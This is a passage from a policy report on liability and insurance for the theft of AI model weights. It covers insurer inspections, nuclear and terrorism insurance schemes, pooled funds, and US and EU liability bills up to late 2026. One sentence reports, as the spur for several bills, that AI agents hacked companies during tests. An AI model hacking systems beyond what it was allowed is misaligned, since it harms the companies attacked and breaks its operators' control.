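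An insurer would need to inspect a developer's security more than once a year, because a developer that met SL4 when it bought a policy might not meet it a week later. CSIS cites an estimate that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

Developers have good reasons to resist such inspections. The insurer's report could become the victims' best evidence, as the Port Authority's own studies did after the 1993 bombing. A spy who stole the report would also learn where to attack. The insurer would need to protect its computers much better than most companies do, and a developer might reasonably doubt that it did.

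Trout prefers a single specialist insurer for the major developers, ideally one they own together. It would see every reported theft and could not lose customers to a less demanding rival. Under joint ownership, each developer would help pay for the others' losses and so have a reason to want them inspected. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government makes catastrophe cover compulsory. The insurer would still have very few thefts to learn from, and the developers might agree to be lenient about one another's security.

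The main benefit of moving from SL3 to SL4 is that it stops more states from stealing the weights. An insurer whose policy excludes all thefts by state hackers would therefore have no reason to charge an SL4 developer less than an SL3 developer, even if it knew exactly how secure each was.

The developer must also face a real threat of liability for harm to outsiders, or its insurer has no reason to price that harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a group advising California on AI policy, which had suggested that insurance could work without liability.

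In the running example, because claims are hard to prove, the developer expects to pay for about 6% of the harm to outsiders, or $1.2 billion per theft. If an insurer covered all of that, did not exclude attacks by states, and knew the exact chance of theft, moving from SL3 to SL4 would cut the premium by $72 million a year. The developer would also save $60 million a year on its own losses, for a total of $132 million, which is less than half of what the added security costs.

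## Nuclear power and terrorism insurance: compulsory cover, liability caps and government backstops

Even if the victims of a stolen model won every lawsuit, they could collect only what the developer and its insurers were able to pay. Congress has faced the same problem with nuclear power and terrorism. In 1957 it began requiring reactor operators to buy insurance, and later to pool their money, in return for a cap on what they could owe. In 2002 it promised to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Both schemes provide money for victims, but neither does much to reward the firms that take the most care.

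### When the developer can't pay

Suppose the developer in the running example could pay only $5 billion after a theft that costs outsiders $20 billion. Its recovery fraction is then at most 25%, just above the 20% needed to justify the $300 million of security spending. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the fraction falls to at most 12.5%, which is too low to justify that spending.

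The developer's limited assets matter less where much of the harm is already uncompensated by law. If courts award compensation for only $6 billion of the $20 billion in harm, the limit costs victims $1 billion, compared with $15 billion if courts awarded the full amount. The limit matters most in the worst attacks. If nine thefts in ten cause $2 billion of harm and the tenth causes $182 billion, as in the earlier example about war exclusions, the developer pays only $2.3 billion on average, or 11.5% of the harm.

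Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it owes more than it can pay, and even Anthropic might be judgment-proof after a $182 billion attack. Trout counts this among the problems that insurance can correct, because a firm pays premiums every year even for harm it could never cover itself. If the law required $20 billion of cover and the insurer knew the exact chance of theft, the extra security would cut the premium by $1.2 billion a year, however little the developer owned. It would be difficult to find an insurer that could sell that much cover.

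### How Price-Anderson works

Reactor builders had the same difficulty in the 1950s. The US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but claims after an accident could exceed everything a company owned. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the existing ways of sharing risk were too weak to reassure the companies. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had almost no accidents to base their rates on. Even after forming a pool, they offered at most $60 million of cover at first, according to a timeline from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that still covers the industry.

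The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of large reactors buy that cover. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the total of $560 million, about 8% of the property damage in the study. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for Congress (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the law was meant to ensure that victims could be paid and to remove a barrier to private investment.

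Congress later replaced the government's share for large reactors with money from the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site.
2. If claims exceed that, all operators share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor they own. With 95 reactors in the pool, this raises up to $15 billion.
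3. A 5% surcharge on those payments can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap.

Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. If victims need the money sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can ask Congress to advance it.

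Nobody has a legal duty to pay for harm above the cap. Under the U.S. Code, Congress will review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary "to provide full and prompt compensation to the public". The President must propose a plan, which may include a tax on the industry, but a later Congress could still refuse to provide the money.

The Act also channels the cost to the operator. If a supplier's faulty valve caused an accident, the operator's insurance would pay for the supplier's liability too, because under the U.S. Code that insurance protects anyone else who may be liable. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. A similar rule for weights would spare a hospital harmed with a stolen model having to work out whether the thief copied the weights from the developer or from the developer's cloud provider.

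After a severe release of radiation, operators must also give up the defence that they were not at fault. Under the NRC's rules, they also give up the defence that a third person's unforeseeable act intervened, which several owners of stolen guns used to escape liability. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their losses.

In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to new reactors licensed up to the end of 2065. Reactors already in it stay covered for as long as they operate.

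### Three Mile Island and acts of war

The Act's main test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, cover was available to those in need, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned unspent money. They also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over residents' economic losses, whereas Colonial Pipeline's victims got nothing for similar losses.

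By the time the last case ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million, including legal costs, which was roughly half of the $140 million available in the first layer. No American nuclear accident has required money from the second layer.

People who said the accident had made them ill did worse. Nearly 2,000 of them lost in court after judges found that the first ten plaintiffs had not shown exposure to enough radiation. The NRC had also decided that the release was not severe enough to require the operator to waive its legal defences. A compulsory fund for stolen weights would have the same weakness, since victims would still need to show that the stolen model caused their losses.

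Damage from a larger accident could easily exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion.

The Act covers theft and sabotage but excludes claims arising from an act of war. If a foreign agent blew up a reactor, victims and insurers could argue over whether the attack was sabotage or an act of war. This exclusion would be a poor model for a law on stolen weights, as would the exemption in the hazardous waste law that protected the airlines after September 11.

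Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw a more useful rule from nuclear power in *Catastrophic Liability*. They write that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility. One of the risks they mention is the theft of a model to speed up weapons development.

### Whether insurers made reactors safer

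American Nuclear Insurers sends its own engineers to inspect plants. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, they gather information for setting premiums and recommend ways to reduce the chance and size of a loss. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold while output per plant has risen, and gives insurers much of the credit.

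The improvement is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to insurers. After Three Mile Island, federal rules became stricter and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Owners also risked losing an expensive reactor. Every plant had these other reasons to improve and was also insured, so there is no uninsured group for comparison.

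There is better evidence that insurers understood the risk. Trout reports that in the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. For a fleet of 95 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies a serious incident about every four years, and the government's implies one about every 200 years.

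Premiums probably added little to safety. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025, so even a 50% discount would save the operator only $550,000 a year. Pressure from other operators may have mattered more, since an accident at one plant could cost all of them money and turn the public against nuclear power. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures operators' plants, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing ignored warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

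INPO's warning carried weight partly because the NRC could shut a plant down. The nuclear example therefore offers some support for inspections by insurers and competitors, but little for the idea that insurance can replace security rules. Trout likewise proposes adding insurance to regulation.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson say its liability cap spares the industry the full cost of a major accident, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money at little public expense. The NRC sided mostly with the supporters in 2021, when it recommended only modest changes to the Act.

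The value of the subsidy depends on how often disasters exceed the cap, which nobody knows. The Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year in 2008, while academic estimates range from about $2 million to more than $20 million.

Trout points out that bankruptcy limits what a firm pays even without a cap. A cap well above the firm's own assets, combined with compulsory insurance up to that amount, can therefore make the firm pay more than unlimited liability would. The developer with $5 billion, for example, would face a larger bill under a $20 billion cap with compulsory cover than under no cap. A company as rich as Anthropic could pay far more than $20 billion, so the cap would mainly reduce what it owed.

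### Terrorism insurance after 2001

The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion, according to Trout, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without it. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most commercial property and liability policies and makes the government share their losses. The terms in force since 2020 are:

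- **Certification:** the Treasury Secretary must certify that the attack was dangerous to life, property or infrastructure and was meant to coerce the public or the government.
- **Trigger:** insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million.
- **Deductible:** each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of policy covered.
- **Federal share:** the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, until insured losses for the year reach $100 billion.
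- **Recoupment:** after all but the largest attacks, the Treasury must collect 140% of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial policies.

Suppose an insurer that collected $1 billion in premiums faces $1 billion of claims. It pays the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $800 million, for a total of $360 million. The Treasury pays $640 million and later collects $896 million from policyholders across the country. A business with excellent security pays the same surcharge rate as one with none, and the Treasury charges nothing before an attack.

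The Treasury has never certified an attack as terrorism, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so it is unclear how well the scheme would work. In 2016 the Treasury confirmed that the scheme includes standalone cyber policies. But a spy who quietly copies a model's weights is not coercing anybody, so the theft would not qualify. A later attack on hospitals using the model might qualify if the attacker was trying to change American policy, but not if the attacker only wanted a ransom.

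The Act's war exception is narrower than those in many insurance policies. The Treasury cannot certify an attack that is part of a war Congress has declared, except for workers' compensation claims, and Congress has not declared a war since 1942. But the government shares only losses that the insurer has agreed to cover. If a policy excludes major cyberattacks by states, as the newer Lloyd's clauses do, the Act does not restore that cover.

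The scheme expires on 31 December 2027 unless Congress extends it again. Congress does not appear to have created a separate backstop for cyberattacks. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that two agencies assess whether one was needed. The Treasury asked for comments that autumn, and the White House promised in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy to explore the idea.

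Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that AI could cause a repeat of what happened after the 2001 terrorist attacks. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. That is a reason for Congress to agree on a backstop before a disaster, while it still has time to attach conditions.

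### What a shared pool would change

Suppose five developers, each with $5 billion to lose, agree to share the cost of the harm from any theft, much as reactor operators do. If a theft causes $20 billion of harm and courts hold the careless developer liable for all of it, victims receive the full amount instead of $5 billion, but that developer pays only its one-fifth share, $4 billion. The table shows how much the careless developer saves under different arrangements by spending $300 million a year on security. The last column includes the $60 million it saves on its own losses.

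| Arrangement | Victims receive | Developer that lost the weights pays | Yearly saving from better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | $5 billion | $5 billion | $360 million |
| Five developers, equal shares | $20 billion | $4 billion | $300 million |
| Ten developers, equal shares | $20 billion | $2 billion | $180 million |
| Five developers, careless one pays first $5 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $360 million |
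| Fixed yearly premium, whatever the security | $20 billion | Nothing extra | $60 million |

With five members and equal shares, the spending barely covers its cost, and with six it would not. A fixed premium is worse because the only losses the developer can then avoid by spending are its own. Making the careless developer pay first preserves its incentive to spend and still gives victims the full $20 billion.

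In the version with five equal shares, one developer's spending also saves the other four a combined $960 million a year. They would therefore gain by paying for inspections, or by refusing to cover a member that failed one. Trout notes that federal law already protects much of the insurance business from antitrust suits, but that this protection does not cover boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a rival arbitrarily.

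A pool of AI developers would be much more fragile than the nuclear one. Each reactor contributes about 1% of the second layer, whereas each of the five developers would have to contribute a fifth. Their combined $25 billion would not cover two thefts in the same year. The members might also all run short of money at once if investors lost confidence in AI. Nuclear Electric requires its members to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral, in case it needs to demand up to ten times their annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. It has never had to make that demand.

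### Nuclear rules for AI

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout thinks raising the cap far above roughly $200 billion would only lead developers to scale back their activity, without making them more careful. The proposal also addresses a winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates the danger moves fastest and wins the market. Insurance premiums would make that developer pay for the risk whatever its managers believed.

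In later work, Trout proposes using compulsory cover to create the single specialist insurer or mutual. Developers would have to insure against catastrophes but not routine claims, and they could not use captives to meet the requirement. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to run a joint company that provides the cover.

Trout and colleagues, a group that includes employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, think ordinary businesses that use AI agents could have billions of dollars of cover by 2030. For the worst catastrophes, they suggest a mutual for developers, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Not every contributor endorses every claim. The terms of such a bond would be hard to write for stolen weights, because investors and developers could argue for years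 over whether a stolen model caused an attack, whereas an earthquake's strength is measured. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises a similar problem with copying nuclear insurance, since people may disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

Weil rejects a liability cap like Price-Anderson's for AI. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, because regulators already know how to keep nuclear plants safe but nobody knows which rules would make advanced AI safe. Weight security differs less from nuclear safety in this respect, since RAND has at least described measures to protect weights against the most capable states. But if no developer has put those measures in place, a low cap would remove one of the few financial reasons to adopt them.

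*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report that Weil co-wrote, recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. Weil has also written that regulators would need to estimate the greatest harm each system was likely to cause to decide how much cover to require. In the running example, requiring $182 billion of cover would in effect ban the developer from operating, because no private insurer could sell that much, while requiring $20 billion would leave most of the harm from the worst attack uninsured.

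### The government as insurer of last resort

Only a government could promise to pay $182 billion. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a public scheme similar to Price-Anderson, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes how such a scheme might charge for the risk. Developers above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee each time they trained a model.

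Trout wants to avoid a mistake in the nuclear scheme, where the government charged operators for its promise by reactor size. The statutory rate is $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat, or $90,000 for a reactor that produces three million kilowatts. Operators paid the same whether they ran a reactor well or badly, so the fee gave them no reason to take more care once they had chosen a design.

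To set a better fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the yearly chance of a disaster above 5%, but the average prediction was that only 20% would, the 30% earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to be honest. Developers would want to understate the risk to keep their fees down, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

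Part of the revenue would go to safety research under a formula that rewards projects with many backers. If one developer gave a project $4 million, it would receive $4 million. If four developers gave $1 million each, it would receive $16 million, with the government adding the other $12 million. Research on weight security could benefit, because a better defence helps every developer but each would prefer a rival to pay for it.

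The fee would in effect be Pigou's tax, as Trout acknowledges, and it has the same difficulty. Trout suggests basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Computing power is a good indicator of how dangerous a stolen model might be, but it doesn't indicate how easily a spy could take it. To make the $300 million of security worthwhile in the running example, the fee would have to fall by at least $240 million a year once the developer had paid for it. Outside experts could not justify such a discount without inspecting the defences.

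### A mandate without liability

In comments for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil and Arnold argue that insurance needs liability behind it. They apply this objection to compulsory insurance too, including where victims have a right to sue but the law is seldom enforced.

In the running example, a law requiring $20 billion of cover would leave the expected bill at $1.2 billion per theft, so better security would still cut the premium by only $72 million a year.

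Price-Anderson avoided much of this problem by changing the liability rules as well. If Congress did the same for stolen weights, developers could no longer escape liability by arguing that they had been careful or that a thief's crime ended their responsibility. They would also have to pay for lost income as well as injuries and damaged equipment. The compensable harm would then be $12 billion. If victims could prove in half of cases which model did the damage, the developer would owe $6 billion on average, a recovery fraction of 30%.

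A developer with only $5 billion would still pay an average of $2.5 billion, too little to justify the security spending. To reach the 20% threshold, it would need to be able to pay $8 billion whenever victims proved their case. Congress would therefore have to require the developer to carry at least $3 billion of insurance on top of its own money, at a premium that reflected its security.

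## Bills and laws on AI developers' liability, 2023 to 2026

A new law could make developers pay for more of the harm done with stolen weights. Lawmakers have proposed many changes to AI liability since 2023, but few of the proposals mention theft. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to guard against the most sophisticated attackers, but the governor vetoed it. The state laws enacted since then mostly require developers to describe their security practices and follow them.

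### The 2023 proposal and the incentive to publish

In November 2023, Mackenzie Arnold presented one of the earliest and most direct proposals on developers' liability to a US Senate forum, on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group now called the Institute for Law & AI. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, warned that the law was unclear about what companies had to do to secure their models, and that courts might treat a criminal's act as ending the developer's responsibility. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked that year, a week after the company announced it.

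Arnold suggested that Congress consider making developers strictly liable for harm from the malicious use of stolen models and openly published weights, or creating a legal duty to keep weights secure.

Arnold also saw a danger in penalising theft alone. A developer could escape liability by publishing its weights, because "what has been published openly can't be stolen". A developer would be unlikely to give away its best model, which is its main product, but it would be more tempted to publish an old one. Suppose an old model earns $50 million a year but adds $100 million a year to the developer's expected liability for theft. Deleting the model would end that liability, which is what strict liability is meant to encourage. But publishing it would also end the liability and might win the company some goodwill, while making the model available to every criminal group.

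Arnold's main remedy was a safe harbour, under which a developer could apply for protection from strict liability. If good security earned that protection, developers would have more reason to invest in it, but still not enough to justify the spending in the running example. The developer in that example expects to pay about 6% of the harm to outsiders, so the $300 million of security spending would save it $180 million a year with a safe harbour and $132 million without one.

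Someone would also have to decide what level of security was adequate. Arnold wanted a qualified agency to keep developers' security duties up to date, which would still require much of the work of writing a mandate.

Arnold also recommends making developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If that rule applied however the attacker obtained the model, it would avoid the incentive to publish the weights, because publishing them would not reduce the developer's liability.

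### California and New York

Three state bills have dealt with weight security in some detail. The state's attorney general would enforce each one, and none would let victims sue under it.

| | California's SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
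| Duty to secure weights | Take reasonable precautions, including against sophisticated attackers | Publish and follow a description of the company's own practices | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The most demanding bill was California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have required reasonable protection against theft by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for state hacking groups and others with similar skill and patience. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September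 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

The penalty alone would have done little to encourage better security. If training used $1 billion of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could reach $100 million. At a 10% yearly chance of theft, that adds only $10 million a year to the expected cost of weak security. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which might have been much larger. Weil and Arnold thought the bill's penalties were appropriate but also wanted strict liability.

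The duty itself might have mattered more, because a victim suing for negligence could have pointed out that the legislature expected developers to prepare for state hackers. A developer could then hardly have called such a theft unforeseeable. The developer could still have argued that its precautions were reasonable and that the best state hackers would have defeated better ones.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, leaves more to the developer's discretion. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But a developer that admits it can't keep out nation states, as Anthropic has, doesn't break a promise if one of them gets in.

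The law's definitions could still help victims in a negligence suit. The text published by the legal database Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as one where a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. By including storage, the legislature recognised that keeping a model can itself be dangerous. But the definition covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover an attack that foreign officers direct step by step.

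New York's RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. That version attributed harm caused by another person to the developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's act was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented that act. The test is similar to the Restatement's rules on intervening crimes, except that victims would lose under its last condition whenever no reasonable security would have stopped the thief. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after the legislature agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 closely.

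### Immunity in exchange for transparency

Some bills would reduce developers' liability. Under this approach, which Haykel (2025) calls the "carrot" in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, the state grants immunity to companies that accept audits or publish information about their models. Haykel calls ordinary liability the "stick" and a fund that pays victims regardless of fault the "net".

SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would restrict claims over stolen weights the most. It covers critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not be liable for these harms if it had published safety and security reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill does not appear to have become law.

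Under a rule like this, a developer whose security was careless but not reckless would owe nothing after a $20 billion attack, though it could still owe money for a smaller attack that wrecked one clinic. In the running example, the $300 million of security spending would save the developer only $60 million a year, all from its own losses. Victims could try to prove recklessness if managers had rejected a specific warning, as the Port Authority's did before the 1993 bombing. But that would give the developer another reason not to commission a report that might contain such a warning.

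Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, is much narrower. It would protect developers that publish certain information about their models from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers rely on AI in their work. NBC News reported that the protection would not extend to recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would leave claims over weight theft much as they are, because a spy using a stolen model is not a professional advising a client.

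### Treating AI models as products

Products liability applies only to those who sell or distribute a product, so a developer would probably not be liable under it for harm done with stolen weights. The most detailed federal liability bill, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would keep that limit. It does not appear to have passed either chamber.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective AI systems. It defines harm to include financial injury, so a business that lost income in a blackout might avoid the economic-loss rule. A claimant could also win without proving that the developer was careless if the system was unreasonably dangerous when misused in a foreseeable way.

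The bill requires the claimant to show that the defect existed "at the time of sale or distribution". A model stolen before release has never been sold or distributed. If the developer already offered the model online, victims could perhaps argue that it should have had safeguards that survive further training. They could not easily base a claim on the developer's poor network security, because the bill covers the design of the system and the warnings that come with it.

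The bill would also let victims sue the company that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. It has no matching rule that would make the developer liable in place of a foreign state that ran the model after a weight theft. But the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so an ordinary negligence claim against the developer should still be possible.

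Two model laws published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, go further. States can adopt them in whole or in part, though none appears to have done so yet. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a court that is deciding whether a model is defective must consider whether the developer took adequate measures to prevent the theft of its weights. The proposal also deals with several of the obstacles that victims of theft would face:

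- **Changes by the thief:** the developer escapes liability only if it proves that a change it could not reasonably have foreseen caused the harm. Removing a model's refusals is easy to foresee.
- **Missing records:** the developer must keep records, including evidence of its security measures, for six years after release. If it cannot produce them, the court may assume the worst.
- **The thief's share:** the developer may have to pay for all of the harm, including the part that a court attributes to whoever used the model.

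Even so, the court would apply the state's existing products liability law to decide whether the model was defective. A developer could argue that this law does not cover a model it never supplied to anyone. The duty to keep records is also tied to a model's release, so victims of harm done with a stolen, unreleased model may not have those records to help them.

The other proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that their most capable models cause. It does not mention theft, but its wording is broad enough to cover harm caused by a stolen copy. The harm must reach a threshold such as 100 deaths, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so a single hospital that suffered $50 million of damage might have no claim.

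This proposal largely removes the incentive to publish weights, because a developer that publishes them is strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for the next five years. Liability for a stolen model has no such end date, so a developer would still have a small incentive to publish an old model, which would limit its liability to five more years.

The liability also extends to the developer of any model from which the harmful one was distilled. That would spare victims the difficult job of telling a stolen copy from a distilled one. But a developer that must pay whether its model was stolen or distilled gains less from guarding its weights.

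### The European Union

The EU's new product liability directive covers products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful, and courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective. The manufacturer's liability stays the same even if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

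All of this would help someone injured because a hacker broke into a product on sale. It may not help someone injured with stolen weights, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The theft of an unreleased model fits the European Court of Justice's description of a similar exemption in the old directive. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case about a kidney that a hospital had ruined with a defective fluid while preparing it for a transplant, the court explained that the exemption mainly covers cases where somebody other than the producer caused the product to leave the manufacturing process.

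The outcome is less clear if the developer already sells access to the model in Europe. Victims could argue that the product was on the market and that poor security made it defective. The developer would answer that it had supplied an online service, and that the copy that did the harm was never on sale.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury and damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work. A patient hurt when attackers shut down a hospital could sue under it, but the hospital could not. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims bring negligence claims over AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Hospitals and other businesses therefore have to rely on each country's own law.

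### The dispute in Washington

By autumn 2026, the Trump administration was presenting lawsuits as its main alternative to new safety rules. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI companies to be "liable for what they build and generate". He complained that they were asking for liability shields or antitrust waivers instead (Uren 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*). Six days later, he told CNBC that the government would not take over the companies' responsibility (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

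The two requests would affect weight security very differently. A liability shield, such as the Illinois bill, reduces what a developer pays after a theft. An antitrust waiver does not affect victims' claims, and it could let rival developers agree to adopt expensive security at the same time, so that none of them falls behind.

Bessent's refusal to grant immunity also preserves a right to sue that may be of little use, because it leaves open whether the law obliges AI companies to keep their models from playing a part in harm. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said nobody had settled that question, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

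Members of Congress drafted several bills, mostly in response to AI agents that had hacked companies during tests. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. After a theft, a court might have to decide whether a limit that the thief could remove with a little further training was reasonable.

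On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act, which would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft as being about harm that developers' own agents cause. A developer would argue that a stolen copy of its model under a foreign intelligence agency's control is that agency's agent.

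On the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that relies more on regulation. Its six principles include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A mandatory standard for weight security would also let victims cite a breach as evidence of carelessness.

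Other drafts could take rights away from victims. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a federal law that would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That could block a state law like the Future of Life Institute's strict liability proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state AI laws.

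Ordinary negligence law does not target AI, so it might still apply under either draft, but developers would probably argue otherwise. In 2023, Arnold urged Congress to prevent that argument by stating in any federal AI law that victims keep their rights under state law.

None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### Whether developers would report a theft

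The administration softened its position during the autumn. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told developers that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and that it would not tolerate delay. In mid-November it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months to encourage companies to report critical incidents voluntarily, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent.

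Victims of weight theft would benefit if developers reported more thefts, since a hospital that doesn't know about a theft is unlikely to sue over it. But the advice concerns action by regulators, and private lawsuits are a much bigger threat to a developer after a theft. In the earlier example about record-keeping, good evidence raised the victims' chance of proving their case from one in ten to six in ten. If reporting a theft had the same effect, it would add $1.2 billion to the developer's expected liability, which is more than any regulator's leniency could offset.

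The fine for not reporting a theft of model weights would have to be far larger than it is now to make developers report. SB 53 requires them to report a theft only if it results in death or injury, and the fine for not doing so is at most $1 million. Protecting developers from victims' claims when they report a theft would encourage reporting more, but it would remove much of their reason to prevent thefts. A legislature could instead reduce damages slightly for prompt reporting and increase them heavily for concealment.

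Experts had low expectations of most such measures even before these disputes. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy, conducted in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, the specialists judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measures were. They were unsure about most of them and grew more doubtful that most were feasible.

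The specialists thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They considered mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular companies or people the least promising. They also thought Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and expected more from the states and from industry.

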